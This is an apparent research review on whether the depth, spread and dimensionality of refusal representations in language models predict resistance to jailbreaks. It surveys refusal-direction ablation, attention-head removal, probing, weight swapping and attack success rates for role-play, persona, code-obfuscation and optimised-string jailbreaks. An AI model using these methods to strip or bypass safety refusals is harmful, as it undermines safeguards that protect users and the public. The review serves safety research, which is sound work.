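# Does the depth of safety representations in a language model predict its resistance to jailbreaks?

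## What the question asks and what a reader needs to know first

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly.

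Researchers can partly work out where in a network a refusal comes from by recording the numbers the network computes while it processes a request. The source differs between models, which suggests the hypothesis that a model is harder to jailbreak if it computes its refusals across more layers and components, or in closer connection with its general abilities.

The question combines two claims. The first is that if many parts of the network contribute to refusal, an attacker has to disturb many parts at once. The second is that if refusal shares its machinery with ordinary understanding, anything that disables refusal should also make the answer worse. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model might spread refusal across hundreds of components and still lose nothing else when someone removes it. People call both properties "deep" safety, and they use the same word for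 several other things, including how far into an answer the effects of safety training extend.

There is little direct evidence. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) tested its attack on three open models and reports that it succeeded 1% of the time on the model with the most widely distributed safety components, compared with 30% and 36% on the other two. The paper acknowledges that three models are too few to establish a general rule.

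An answer would be useful because people now measure robustness mostly by running a list of known attacks and counting successes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for the safety research organisation FAR.AI. They collected 67 attack building blocks and tested 1,000 random combinations of them on four leading AI products, then 500 combinations that experts had put together from the same blocks. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one risk area. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the experts' combinations were universal jailbreaks.

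The two methods did agree closely about where the weak points were, so a fixed list is a decent way to rank weak systems. It is less useful for strong ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero under both methods, so neither method can show which system is closer to breaking. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which they describe as powerful but often more complex and expensive. If some measurement of a model's internals tracked its resistance to jailbreaks, developers could use it as a warning when no attack on the list succeeds.

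### How the network computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at any point is called an activation.

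Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working on the last token can look back at an earlier word and copy something about it forward. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, small networks of artificial neurons) work on each position separately. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer does this:

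$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

After the last layer the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The plus signs matter for the spread claim because they mean that every component adds its output to a shared total. A researcher can therefore ask how much each head or MLP block contributed to some quantity, and whether a few supplied most of it or many supplied a little. A "direction" is a fixed pattern across the entries of the vector, and an activation can have a lot of that pattern or very little. Many researchers think models represent concepts, at least roughly, as directions.

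### How developers teach refusal

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which has most of the final model's knowledge but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions but refuse some of them. Developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to make answers that people or other AI systems rate highly more likely. Recent models also learn to reason at length before they answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this reasoning lets a model apply the company's written policies to a request. OpenAI also trains on attacks generated by other AI models.

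Post-training may change the network less than its effect on behaviour suggests. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 blog post previewing a paper of nearly the same name, describes a search for a refusal circuit, a specific set of attention heads and neurons that makes the model refuse. The researchers found rough outlines of one but learned little from them. Drawing on other work, they guessed that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing mechanisms and creates little that is new.

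*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) describes a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) of a model trained to avoid toxic language. Lee and colleagues found that the training had added only a small offset distributed over the layers, leaving the toxic knowledge intact and easy to bring back. A safety change can therefore touch many layers and still be slight, so any protection gained by spreading safety across layers can't come from the number of layers alone.

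### Jailbreaks and the access they need

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains a harmful answer:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful answers obtained}}{\text{harmful requests tried}}$$

A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak, and judges make mistakes. Ball and colleagues tried 24 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on one open model, Vicuna 13B. Both of their judges overestimated the success of an attack whose task involved repeating malicious examples already in the prompt.

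Their results also show how much the success rate depends on the attack. A role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests, compared with 84% for an attack that imposed odd style rules, 33% for one that set the request in a poem, and 4% for one that translated it into Italian. A single figure for Vicuna's robustness would mean little without a list of the attacks used to measure it.

For the question of internals, the useful way to sort attacks is by what the attacker changes and what access that takes.

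| Class of attack | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and role-play | The phrasing or the setting of the request | Ordinary use of the model |
| Optimised text | Extra text found by automated search | Ordinary use to deliver it; the search may need the weights or many queries |
| Forced opening | The first words of the model's answer | Control over part of the answer, which open models and some services allow |
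| Changes to weights or activations | The network itself | A copy of the weights |

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* groups attacks made through the prompt slightly differently, into context-based, rewriting and optimisation-based attacks.

That 2025 analysis concludes that jailbreaks interfere with several stages of a model's processing and do not depend on a single loophole.

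Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why prompt attacks work, and Ball and colleagues take up their account. The first is that a model's training goals compete, because it has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse, and a prompt can bring the two into conflict. The second is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining did, so the model can handle some kinds of input that it has never learned to refuse.

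The most important distinction in the table is between the last row and the other three. Someone with the weights can delete part of the computation, while someone with only a prompt can add text that may or may not change the activations as intended. The question about deep safety is mainly about prompts, since that is how most people reach the most capable models. But much of the evidence about internals comes from experiments on the network itself, and applying it to prompts requires a further argument.

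### The refusal direction

The best-known of these experiments is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to start its answer. For each layer $l$ and token position $i$ they then subtracted one average from the other:

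$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The refusal direction is the candidate that had the strongest effect on refusal in a separate validation set while disturbing other behaviour least.

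They tested both removing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the residual stream made the models answer harmful requests they had refused before, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The result also bears on entanglement, because removing refusal barely changed the models' general abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Only scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, and some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse. On this evidence, refusal in the models of 2024 was barely entangled with general abilities.

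In the paper's comparison, such models were not all easy to jailbreak by prompt. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), removing the direction gave attack success rates between 61% and 80% on all six Llama-2 and Qwen models. Jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded on less than 1% of requests to the Llama-2 models and on 28% to 42% of requests to the Qwen models. Part of the gap between the two families may come from Llama-2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines and was in place for the human-written attacks.

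There is some evidence, though only from one string on one model, that prompt attacks act on the same refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took an optimised string that jailbroke a small Qwen model and measured the activation along this direction with and without it. The string lowered the activation to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the added string.

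Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction for Vicuna in much the same way, from pairs of harmful and harmless questions, and similarly found that successful jailbreaks tended to weaken it, though to varying degrees. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that such a direction still separated harmful from harmless requests even when a jailbreak string succeeded. Later research could reconcile these results. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal and leave the internal signal of harm in place.

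The single direction now looks like a simplification. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), also discussed in *Minionese*, found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still applies the same subtraction to newer open models, but with refused and non-refused prompts instead of harmful and harmless ones.

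The 2024 finding of a single direction also doesn't show how widely the computation is spread across the model, because many attention heads and MLP blocks in many layers can write to the same direction.

### The model and the filters around it

"Robustness" here means the model's own resistance to jailbreaks, without the filters that commercial products add. These filters are separate classifiers that inspect requests, answers or the model's activations and step in when they detect misuse, so they can change what a jailbreak test measures. For example, Anthropic fitted Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that hand cybersecurity requests over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who sends Fable 5 such a request may be studying the classifier and Opus 4.8's reply.

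OpenAI publishes results for the model layer alone. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because OpenAI generates its fixed jailbreak tests by using attacker models against its earlier models, so those models are bound to do badly. However, half of the prompts in the fixed tests come from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which provides some check on whether the new resistance generalises.

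GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two systems on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. The two tests used different prompts and different standards of success, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Still, the model on its own let through four in ten adversarial cyber requests, while the product built on it held against 1,500 attack combinations, and filters are a likely reason for the difference. Outside rankings of commercial systems are therefore poor data for testing a hypothesis about what happens inside the network. Most of the usable evidence comes from open models, which researchers can run without filters and whose internals they can study. These models are smaller and less capable than the systems people worry about most.

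## What deep safety can mean and how it is measured

"Deep" safety can refer to at least five properties of a model. A model can have some of them without the others, so a claim that deep safety resists jailbreaks means little unless we know which property was measured.

| Property | What it describes | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | How far into the generated answer safety training has changed the model's behaviour | The gap between the aligned and base models' next-token probabilities at each position in the answer |
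| Layer location | Which layers, early, middle or late, the safety computation depends on | The average layer number, weighted by each layer's contribution to refusal |
| Spread | How many layers, attention heads or neurons share the safety computation, and how evenly | The effective number of contributing layers |
| Refusal dimension | How many separate directions in activation space carry refusal | The stable rank of a set of refusal directions |
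| Entanglement | How far removing or altering safety also changes general abilities | The drop in ability scores when someone removes refusal |

In a 32-layer model, every layer could contribute equally to refusal while writing along the same direction. The model's spread would be as high as possible, but its refusal dimension would be one. Anyone with the weights could remove all 32 layers' contributions to refusal at once by erasing that direction from the residual stream. If safety training had also changed only the first few words of the model's answers, and erasing the direction did not lower its score on a mathematics test, the model would have low token depth and low entanglement despite its maximum spread.

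The models that Arditi and colleagues studied in 2024 were at least partly like this, since one direction controlled refusal and erasing it did little damage to the models' other abilities.

### Putting numbers on spread and dimension

To measure spread, a researcher estimates how much each layer contributes to refusal and scales the contributions so that they add up to 1. If $p_l$ is the share of layer $l$, the effective number of layers is

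$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_l p_l^2}$$

Four layers with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $1/0.52$, or about 1.9, so they count as roughly two equal layers. Eight layers with equal shares give 8. The same formula works for attention heads or neurons.

The shares are hard to determine. The formula assumes that every contribution is positive and that a layer's contribution doesn't depend on what the other layers are doing, but experiments on refusal contradict both assumptions.

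For dimension, the ordinary rank of a matrix is too generous, because it counts every independent direction in the matrix, however faint. Stable rank discounts the faint ones:

$$\operatorname{srank}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The squared Frobenius norm, $\|A\|_F^2$, is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. The spectral norm, $\|A\|_2$, is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector of length 1. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the amounts by which it stretches along its separate axes, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. A matrix with 3, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 3 but a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because it stretches one direction more than the others. If all three diagonal entries are 3, the stable rank is 3.

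The measured rank depends heavily on which matrix is used. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. The change in weights had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. They then repeated the training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns an add-on of limited rank. A rank-1 add-on made the model about as safe as full training did.

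So most of the directions that full training changed were not needed to refuse plain harmful requests. They might still help against jailbreaks, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks.

### What each instrument can detect

Researchers use four main tools to locate refusal, which test for different things. For example, a probe tests whether the activations contain information about harm, while ablation tests whether a part of the model is necessary for refusal by removing it and checking whether refusals stop.

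Block swapping and causal tracing test whether part of a model is sufficient to produce refusal. In block swapping, the researcher copies some of an aligned model's weights into its base model and checks whether the base model starts to refuse. In causal tracing, the researcher copies activations from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one. A part can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse, and this difference explains many disagreements about where refusal is located.

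Probes give the weakest evidence about how widely safety is spread across layers. Suppose only layer 8 of a 32-layer model writes a harm signal. Later layers add their own updates to the residual stream, so the signal remains through layer 32 unless one of them cancels it. A probe would then succeed at every layer from 8 onwards, which would look like safety spread over 25 layers even though the effective number of layers writing the signal is 1.

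Signals usually persist from layer to layer, so being able to decode one at many layers doesn't show that many layers help compute it. Sometimes, though, a signal becomes hard to decode at later layers. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of refusal in a multilingual model, a probe for the language of the prompt was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18.

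One remedy is to read each layer's update before it is added to the residual stream. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared this reading with one from the residual stream itself in two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They calculated a refusal direction from each reading and amplified it on jailbreak prompts. The direction from the update made the models refuse more of the prompts, while the direction from the residual stream led to degenerate text. This seems to conflict with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who induced refusals with a direction from the residual stream, and the reason for the difference isn't clear.

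Even a probe that reads the fresh update can find a clear signal at a place that has no control over refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan found this in Falcon-Mamba, a language model that passes information between positions through a recurrent update instead of attention. They probed an internal quantity that sets how much each token writes to the model's memory. The probe scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of harmful from harmless prompts. The prompts had matching surface features, and a probe that used only those features scored 0.54. The internal quantity therefore tracked meaning, but it was not the site that controlled refusal.

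Ablation comes closer to showing cause and effect, but it can overstate or understate a part's importance. It understates importance when the model has backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier refusal features. In a model with many such backups, removing any one part changes little, even if removing them all would stop the model from refusing.

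Ablation can also overstate a component's importance, because there is more than one way to remove it. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, tested two methods on Llama-2-7b-chat. One forced an attention head to attend equally to every position up to the current one, so it could no longer pick out the important words. The other shrank the head's output to nearly zero. They used each method to find the most important heads across a set of harmful prompts, then removed one to five of them.

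Equal attention raised the attack success rate by an average of 0.68 on one prompt set and 0.63 on another. Shrinking the output raised it by 0.02 and 0.00 on the same sets. The two methods' lists of the ten most important heads barely overlapped.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract crucial information from the prompt. They add that an ablated part's influence may persist because models are redundant, so shrinking can miss important heads. Some of the damage may instead come from the average of the prompt that a head with equal attention still adds to the residual stream at full strength.

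Removing many parts of a model at once can break it, and a broken model can look safe. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Qwen-7B-Chat. Confused replies, which began by apologising for not understanding the question, made up 0% of the model's replies with 50 attention heads removed, 4% with 100 and 46% with 200. A judge may mark such replies as harmless, so an attack success rate that stops rising late in an ablation experiment is poor evidence of backup safety mechanisms.

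### Why two rankings of the same model's heads disagree

Zhou and colleagues found that the most important head in Llama-2-7b-chat was in layer 2 of 32. Huang and colleagues also ranked this model's heads, and the ones consistently near the top were much later, in layers 12 and 16.

The rankings measure different things. Zhou and colleagues disabled each head and measured how far the model's final-layer activations on harmful prompts moved. Huang and colleagues left the model running and measured how much of each head's output $\mathbf{O}_h$, at the last token of the prompt, lay along the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$:

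$$s_h = \frac{|\mathbf{O}_h \cdot \mathbf{r}|}{\|\mathbf{r}\|}$$

A head in layer 2 that detects a dangerous word could be essential to all later processing yet write nothing along the refusal direction, so it would place high in the first ranking and low in the second. A later head that turns an existing harm signal into refusal would score well on the formula, even if another head could replace it. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head that pushes against refusal scores as highly as one that pushes towards it.

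Zhou and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 0.04 to 0.64 by disabling only the top-ranked attention head for each prompt. Huang and colleagues removed heads by the dozen, and in their worked example Llama-3 gives a harmful answer with 50 heads removed. Both results could plausibly describe one chain of computation, but they suggest very different answers about how widely safety is spread across heads. Comparing that spread between two models would require using the same ranking method on both.

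In a third experiment, refusal appeared even more widely distributed. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examined harmless requests that a Llama model wrongly refused. It replaced one attention head's output with the output from a similar prompt that the model had answered. The most effective heads, all in late layers, changed the decision in only 3 of 49 cases. The paper suggests that refusal depends on circuits spread over many layers. That may be right, but the experiment changed heads only at the prompt's final token, and causal tracing indicates that the strongest signal can come at an earlier token.

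### The case for the middle layers

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced refusal across layers and token positions. They wrote 40 pairs of prompts that differed in a key term, such as a question about making a bomb and the same question about making a cake. They copied activations from the run on the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request.

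Copying the activations at the harmful word itself triggered refusals even from early layers, as expected, because the copy includes the word's meaning. At the tokens just after the harmful word, copying early-layer activations did almost nothing, while copying middle-layer activations had the strongest effect, which suggests that the model builds the refusal there. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Researchers usually extract refusal directions from the end of the prompt, so they may be measuring the signal after its peak.

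Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by swapping weights. They used two pairs of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one pair built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Each pair had a safety-trained model and a counterpart without that training. They tested with harmful requests that the trained model refused and the counterpart answered.

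Copying the MLP weights transferred much more refusal than copying the attention weights. In the Qwen pair, copying all the MLP weights into the counterpart model produced refusals on 61 of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 8 for all the attention weights. Copying the MLP weights also caused more over-refusal, with refusals on 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for attention.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one by one, each time choosing the block that restored the most refusals. They ran six searches, on three prompt sets for each pair, and chose the block covering layers 8 to 11 first every time.

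This is the best evidence for a consistent location, but it's weaker than it sounds. On one of the three prompt sets, several blocks tied for the most refusals in both model pairs, so a tie-break on other safe answers decided the order. On its own, the block restored between 0 and 2 refusals out of 30 in the Llama pair. In the Qwen pair it restored 13 out of 100, compared with 11 for the block at layers 20 to 23.

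The same data can also support the opposite description. Zong and colleagues swapped the seven blocks of the Qwen pair individually, and on one prompt set the swaps restored 2, 3, 7, 6, 3, 3 and 1 refusals. For these counts, the formula for spread gives an effective number of about 5.3 blocks out of 7, which is closer to even than to concentrated. The counts are small and the models' answers are partly random, so a few chance refusals may make the spread look more even than it is.

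Swapping larger parts of the network didn't give a consistent location either. In the Qwen pair, swapping in the second half restored 44 refusals out of 100 and the first half only 24, although layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. But in the Llama pair, on one prompt set, the first half restored 18 refusals out of 30 and the second half none.

A deeper problem with assigning shares is that the blocks' effects don't add up. On the prompt set where the Llama pair refused most, its eight blocks restored 3 refusals in total when swapped individually and 21 when swapped together. In the Qwen pair, refusals on the 100-prompt test rose from 13 to 64 as the first six blocks were added, then fell to 61 with the seventh. In five of the six searches, adding a block reduced refusals at some point, so a single effective number can't describe how the blocks contribute in different combinations.

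The answer "middle layers" may also describe only one stage of the process. In the model that *Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines, the middle layers detect harm and the late layers produce the refusal, so the layers a researcher reports would depend on which of the two they looked for. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grew from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, and it was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 raised the probability of refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output.

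In a small replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 12 had the strongest effect. Erasing layer 12's refusal direction at all 32 layers gave an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful prompts. Erasing each layer's own direction also gave 97%, and doing so at every layer except layer 12 gave 98%. These results can be over-read as proof that refusal is redundant across layers.

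The ablation therefore didn't have to include layer 12. This doesn't show that the model would still refuse without layer 12, because the ablation at layer 13 and beyond could erase whatever layer 12 had written. To test for redundancy, someone would have to disable layers one at a time, then in groups, and see when refusals stop.

### One refusal direction or several

The evidence for more than one refusal direction is stronger than the evidence for any particular location, but it is easy to draw the opposite conclusion about robustness from the one it supports. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with an optimiser instead of subtracting average activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that erasing it make the model answer harmful requests without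 changing its answers to harmless ones.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction met both conditions. They call such a region a concept cone. Given $N$ perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$, the cone contains every mixture of them with no negative amounts, apart from zero itself:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;\middle|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \right\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

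The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. According to the research group's summary, TUM's *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones.

By definition, erasing any one direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone is supposed to be enough to stop the model refusing. An attacker with access to the activations would have many directions to choose from and would need only one, so the cone is closer to the opposite of five layers of protection. A model with redundant protection would keep refusing until someone had erased all five directions. Both kinds of model could have a "refusal dimension" of five.

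The perpendicular vectors in a cone also may not be independent. Later layers are nonlinear, so erasing one direction can change how strongly another appears in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected across layers. They still found several refusal directions that passed.

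*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* shows how much the apparent number of refusal directions depends on the intervention. It covers 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for lack of information or ability as well as for safety. The directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding most of them made the models refuse nearly everything, as though there were only one direction. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had a weaker effect in Llama and left Qwen's refusal rate unchanged at about half. The effects of erasing directions varied more. Depending on the category and the model, erasing a single category's direction stopped between 0% and 73.5% of the refusals in a mixed test. Erasing a single direction calculated from all 11 categories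 stopped 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma.

Eleven different directions can still have one dominant component in common. If 11 directions of unit length each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to all the others, the matrix with these directions as rows has a squared Frobenius norm of 11 and a squared spectral norm of $1 + 10 \times 0.5 = 6$, so its stable rank is 11/6, or about 1.8. The paper found a similar pattern when it broke the activations down into finer features. The categories shared a core of refusal features, and each also had some of its own.

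Counting refusal directions is getting faster. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) extracts multi-dimensional refusal subspaces from Qwen models in seconds, including from reasoning models, whose long outputs make older methods compute-intensive. The subspaces also worked better for ablation than those from alternative methods. We don't yet know how they relate to the subspaces other methods find, so for now the number of refusal dimensions in two models can be compared only if the same method produced both counts.

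The choice of direction also affects measured entanglement. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimised directions to remove refusal, which reduced the resulting drop in performance on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, by 40% on average. Part of the drop seen with earlier directions therefore came from their imprecision.

### Finding a part and knowing where to change it

Even correctly identifying where refusal happens in a model may not show where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing could identify layers that seemed to store a fact, but this didn't tell researchers which layer was best to edit in order to change that fact.

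Results on refusal since then are mixed. Zhou and colleagues replaced all the attention weights in a safety-trained model with those of its base model, and it stayed nearly as safe. But disabling one of the important heads made the model unsafe. The attention heads apparently learned in pretraining to do work that refusal needs, so a head can be critical to safety even if safety training barely changed it. This would also explain why Zong and colleagues restored so little refusal by copying attention weights, because safety training would have changed those weights too little for the copy to matter.

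Bosco and Srinivasan found that where a refusal direction is added can make almost no difference. They added the same amount of one direction to either the attention output or the residual stream, and the reductions in attack success were statistically indistinguishable. The reduction did depend on where they had measured the direction.

Location does seem to help in choosing which layers to train, however. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that updating only 16 middle layers was often enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests while keeping its reasoning ability, and that updating early or late layers worked less well. This fits the tracing and block-swapping results better than the work on facts would suggest. But the finding is about where refusal is easiest to add, which may not predict how easily a prompt can get around it.

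## Why spreading safety might stop jailbreaks, and when it would not

The argument that spreading refusal over more of the network makes it harder to suppress has four premises:

1. A jailbreak works by suppressing particular mechanisms inside the model.
2. A model with more of these mechanisms keeps some of them working under attack.
3. The mechanisms that keep working are enough to produce a refusal.
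4. No single prompt can cheaply suppress them all.

The argument depends on all four. It applies only to attacks made through prompts, because someone with the weights can erase the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did.

### Independent checks and common causes

Suppose a model has $k$ separate checks, any one of which can make it refuse, and a jailbreak gets past each with probability $p$. If the checks fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is $p^k$. With $p = 0.5$, a jailbreak gets past one check half the time, five checks 3.1% of the time and ten checks 0.1% of the time.

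Now suppose there is also a probability $c$ that a single feature of the prompt defeats every check together:

$$P(\text{jailbreak}) = c + (1-c)\,p^k$$

With five checks and $c = 0.3$, the jailbreak succeeds 32% of the time. Adding five more checks lowers this only to 30%, and no number of checks can lower it below $c$. Halving $c$ with five checks lowers it to 18%. These values are invented, but in general, after the first few checks, making the checks more independent helps much more than adding more of them.

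A high $c$ is plausible in a transformer because the prompt enters before the first layer and its early effects carry through to every later component. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) describes refusal as depending on an earlier step in which the model identifies harm. If 20 attention heads in ten layers all depend on that step, a prompt that makes the request look harmless switches off all 20, although a measure of spread would still count them all.

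### Perceiving harm and deciding to refuse

Whether spreading refusal helps therefore depends on what a jailbreak changes. If the model still represents the request as harmful and only the decision to refuse fails, extra routes from that representation to refusal should help. They don't help when the jailbreak stops the model from representing the request as harmful, because every route then starts from the same error.

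In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request. They looked at plain requests that the model had handled wrongly, such as harmful ones it had answered. Activations for these harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled those for other accepted requests at the end of the whole prompt. The earlier position therefore seems to encode harm and the later one refusal. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

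They also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They gave the model a harmless request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A commenter on the blog post, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is not a refusal, because a model that refuses declines to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly trigger words with a sense of refusal. But "No" is also the correct answer for a harmless request, so the test can't show whether the refusal direction produces refusal words or does nothing. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, because the answer changed.

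Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. More routes from the harm signal to refusal might help against those types.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) concluded instead in *JailbreakLens* that jailbreaks succeed by distorting how the model represents harm. The later version of this work, *JailbreakScope* by He, Wang and colleagues, covers seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless rewrites of them, such as how to steal personal information and how to protect it, then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts. In Llama-2-7b, the probes classified attacks that used nested fiction or disguised the request as a table or code as safe at every layer. They classified prompts from two other attacks as safe in the early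 layers but harmful by the last ones, and some of these prompts still jailbroke the model.

The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because the probes He et al. used to measure perceived harm may have measured how close the model was to refusing. They placed the probes at the last token of the prompt. If that token comes after the chat markers, it is where Zhao et al. found that the model encodes refusal rather than harm. The words associated with two of the three kinds of probe also suggest that they measured refusal, since the "safe" end of the scale corresponded to words like "Sure" and the "harmful" end to words like "cannot".

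The same doubt applies to another of their main results. Across the five models, the probe's reading correlated at 0.64 to 0.79 with the activity of components that promote words of agreement or refusal. That correlation would be expected if the probe was itself detecting refusal.

Ball and colleagues found a weakened harm signal in Vicuna. This is better evidence that perception can change, because they measured the signal at the last token of the request.

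Whether spreading safety stops a jailbreak probably depends on the attack. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals during successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B. A persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. An attack in which another AI model rewrites the request suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active. Code obfuscation suppressed both, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

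Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that the two signals would rise together on harmful inputs, with these effects on attack success rates:

| Attack class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 47.0% | 6.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 29.0% |

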